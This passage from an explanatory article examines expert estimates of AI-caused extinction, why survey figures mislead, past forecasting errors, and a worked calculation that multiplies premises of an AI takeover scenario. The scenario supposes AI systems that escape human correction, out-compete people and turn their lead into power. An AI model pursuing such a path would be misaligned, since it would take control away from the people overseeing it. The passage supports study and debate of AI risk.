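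Some critics don't accept the argument as a scientific claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is fair to a story in which a superintelligence wins by some unknown method. It is less fair to the early premises, because evidence could count against them. METR, for example, could have found no acceleration at Anthropic.

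El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares the argument with evidence. He found no case of sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself without people, and there was still none a year later. His evidence on slowing progress is weaker. Research spending rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025 while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, but those gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%. He concluded that talk of extinction distracts people from the power a few companies already have.

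### Why the percentages are weak evidence

Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference.

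Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the objection that asking about extinction may itself make extinction seem more likely. Portfolio reports that in another survey, which let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

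Even the people who report forecasts can get the wording wrong. Experts predicted that 23% of FRI's panel would say a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 came closest to what had happened. FRI once reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, records the correction.

Estimates quoted side by side often describe different outcomes. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those categories cover much more than extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the last three estimates in the table.

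| Who gave the estimate | Chance | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | About 33% | A "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome |
| AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 (median) | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline |
| FRI's worried group (median) | 20% | An existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| FRI's sceptics (median) | 0.12% | An existential catastrophe by 2100 |
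| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no deadline given |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Williams may not be more pessimistic than Irving. If Williams thought there was a 60% chance that regulation would remove the danger, for instance, his overall estimate would be 0.4 × 70%, or 28%.

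Some recent warnings don't include a number. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. "Reasonable" could mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Even most people who fear AI takeover expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

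Surveys can also mislead because of who answers. About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and 51% of those respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only about 34% of everyone invited.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by hiding the topic in its invitations and paying people to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions put them off. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran that survey, found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could compare only characteristics such as where people worked, not the opinions of those who never replied. The 2024 sample probably also included too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

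Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the high figure partly to who chose to attend.

Even a perfect sample would not fix the biggest problem, that nobody has a record of predicting events like this. Forecasters can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days when they give a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can check predictions about superintelligence this way. The researchers behind the 2023 survey warned that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

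### Forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long AI's time horizon for 80% success on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. At the time, the longest horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of roughly that length for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

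These mistakes are a good reason to raise estimates for the early premises, but not for the later ones. Someone who doubted the danger because powerful AI seemed a century away should now worry more. The Olympiad gives little new reason for worry to people who always expected powerful AI soon but thought humans would keep control of it.

### What happens when you multiply the premises

Another way to estimate the danger is to give each premise a probability and multiply these together. In the invented example below, each figure is the probability of a premise if the earlier ones are true, except that unforeseen harm and out-competition are alternatives, and either is enough.

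| Premise | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI speeds up AI research | 80% | 95% |
| 2. The gains compound quickly | 40% | 70% |
| 3. AI systems do harm that people can't foresee | 30% | 60% |
| 4. AI systems out-compete people | 30% | 60% |
| 5. Their lead becomes power | 30% | 60% |
| 6. People don't correct course in time | 40% | 70% |

If unforeseen harm and out-competition are independent, the sceptic's probability of at least one of them is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The worried researcher's is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The totals are then

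Sceptic: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.51 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 2%

Worried researcher: 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.84 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 23%

The two sets of estimates differ by at most 30 percentage points on any single premise, but one overall probability is 12 times the other. The larger gap in FRI's study could also come from several smaller disagreements rather than one huge one. If an argument had five steps, assigning each about 26% would give an overall probability of 0.12%, while assigning each about 72% would give almost 20%.

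This method can easily go wrong because the premises are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to improve and hard to control, in which case each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five figures gives about 3%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%.

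One premise being true can also make another less likely. A frightening burst of AI progress, for instance, might make governments act sooner. In principle the table accounts for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but such estimates are hard to make honestly. By the fifth premise, the sceptic has to imagine having already been wrong about several things, and then estimate the next probability as someone in that world would.

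The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. It counts only cases with an intelligence explosion, but AI could out-compete people over decades without one. The sceptic gives an explosion a 32% chance, leaving a 68% chance that there isn't one. If the sceptic's figures for out-competition, power and failure to respond also apply in that case, the slow route adds 0.68 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 2.4%. That more than doubles the sceptic's total, to 4.4%. A small group of people might also use obedient AI to take power from everyone else, but the table includes no probability for this.
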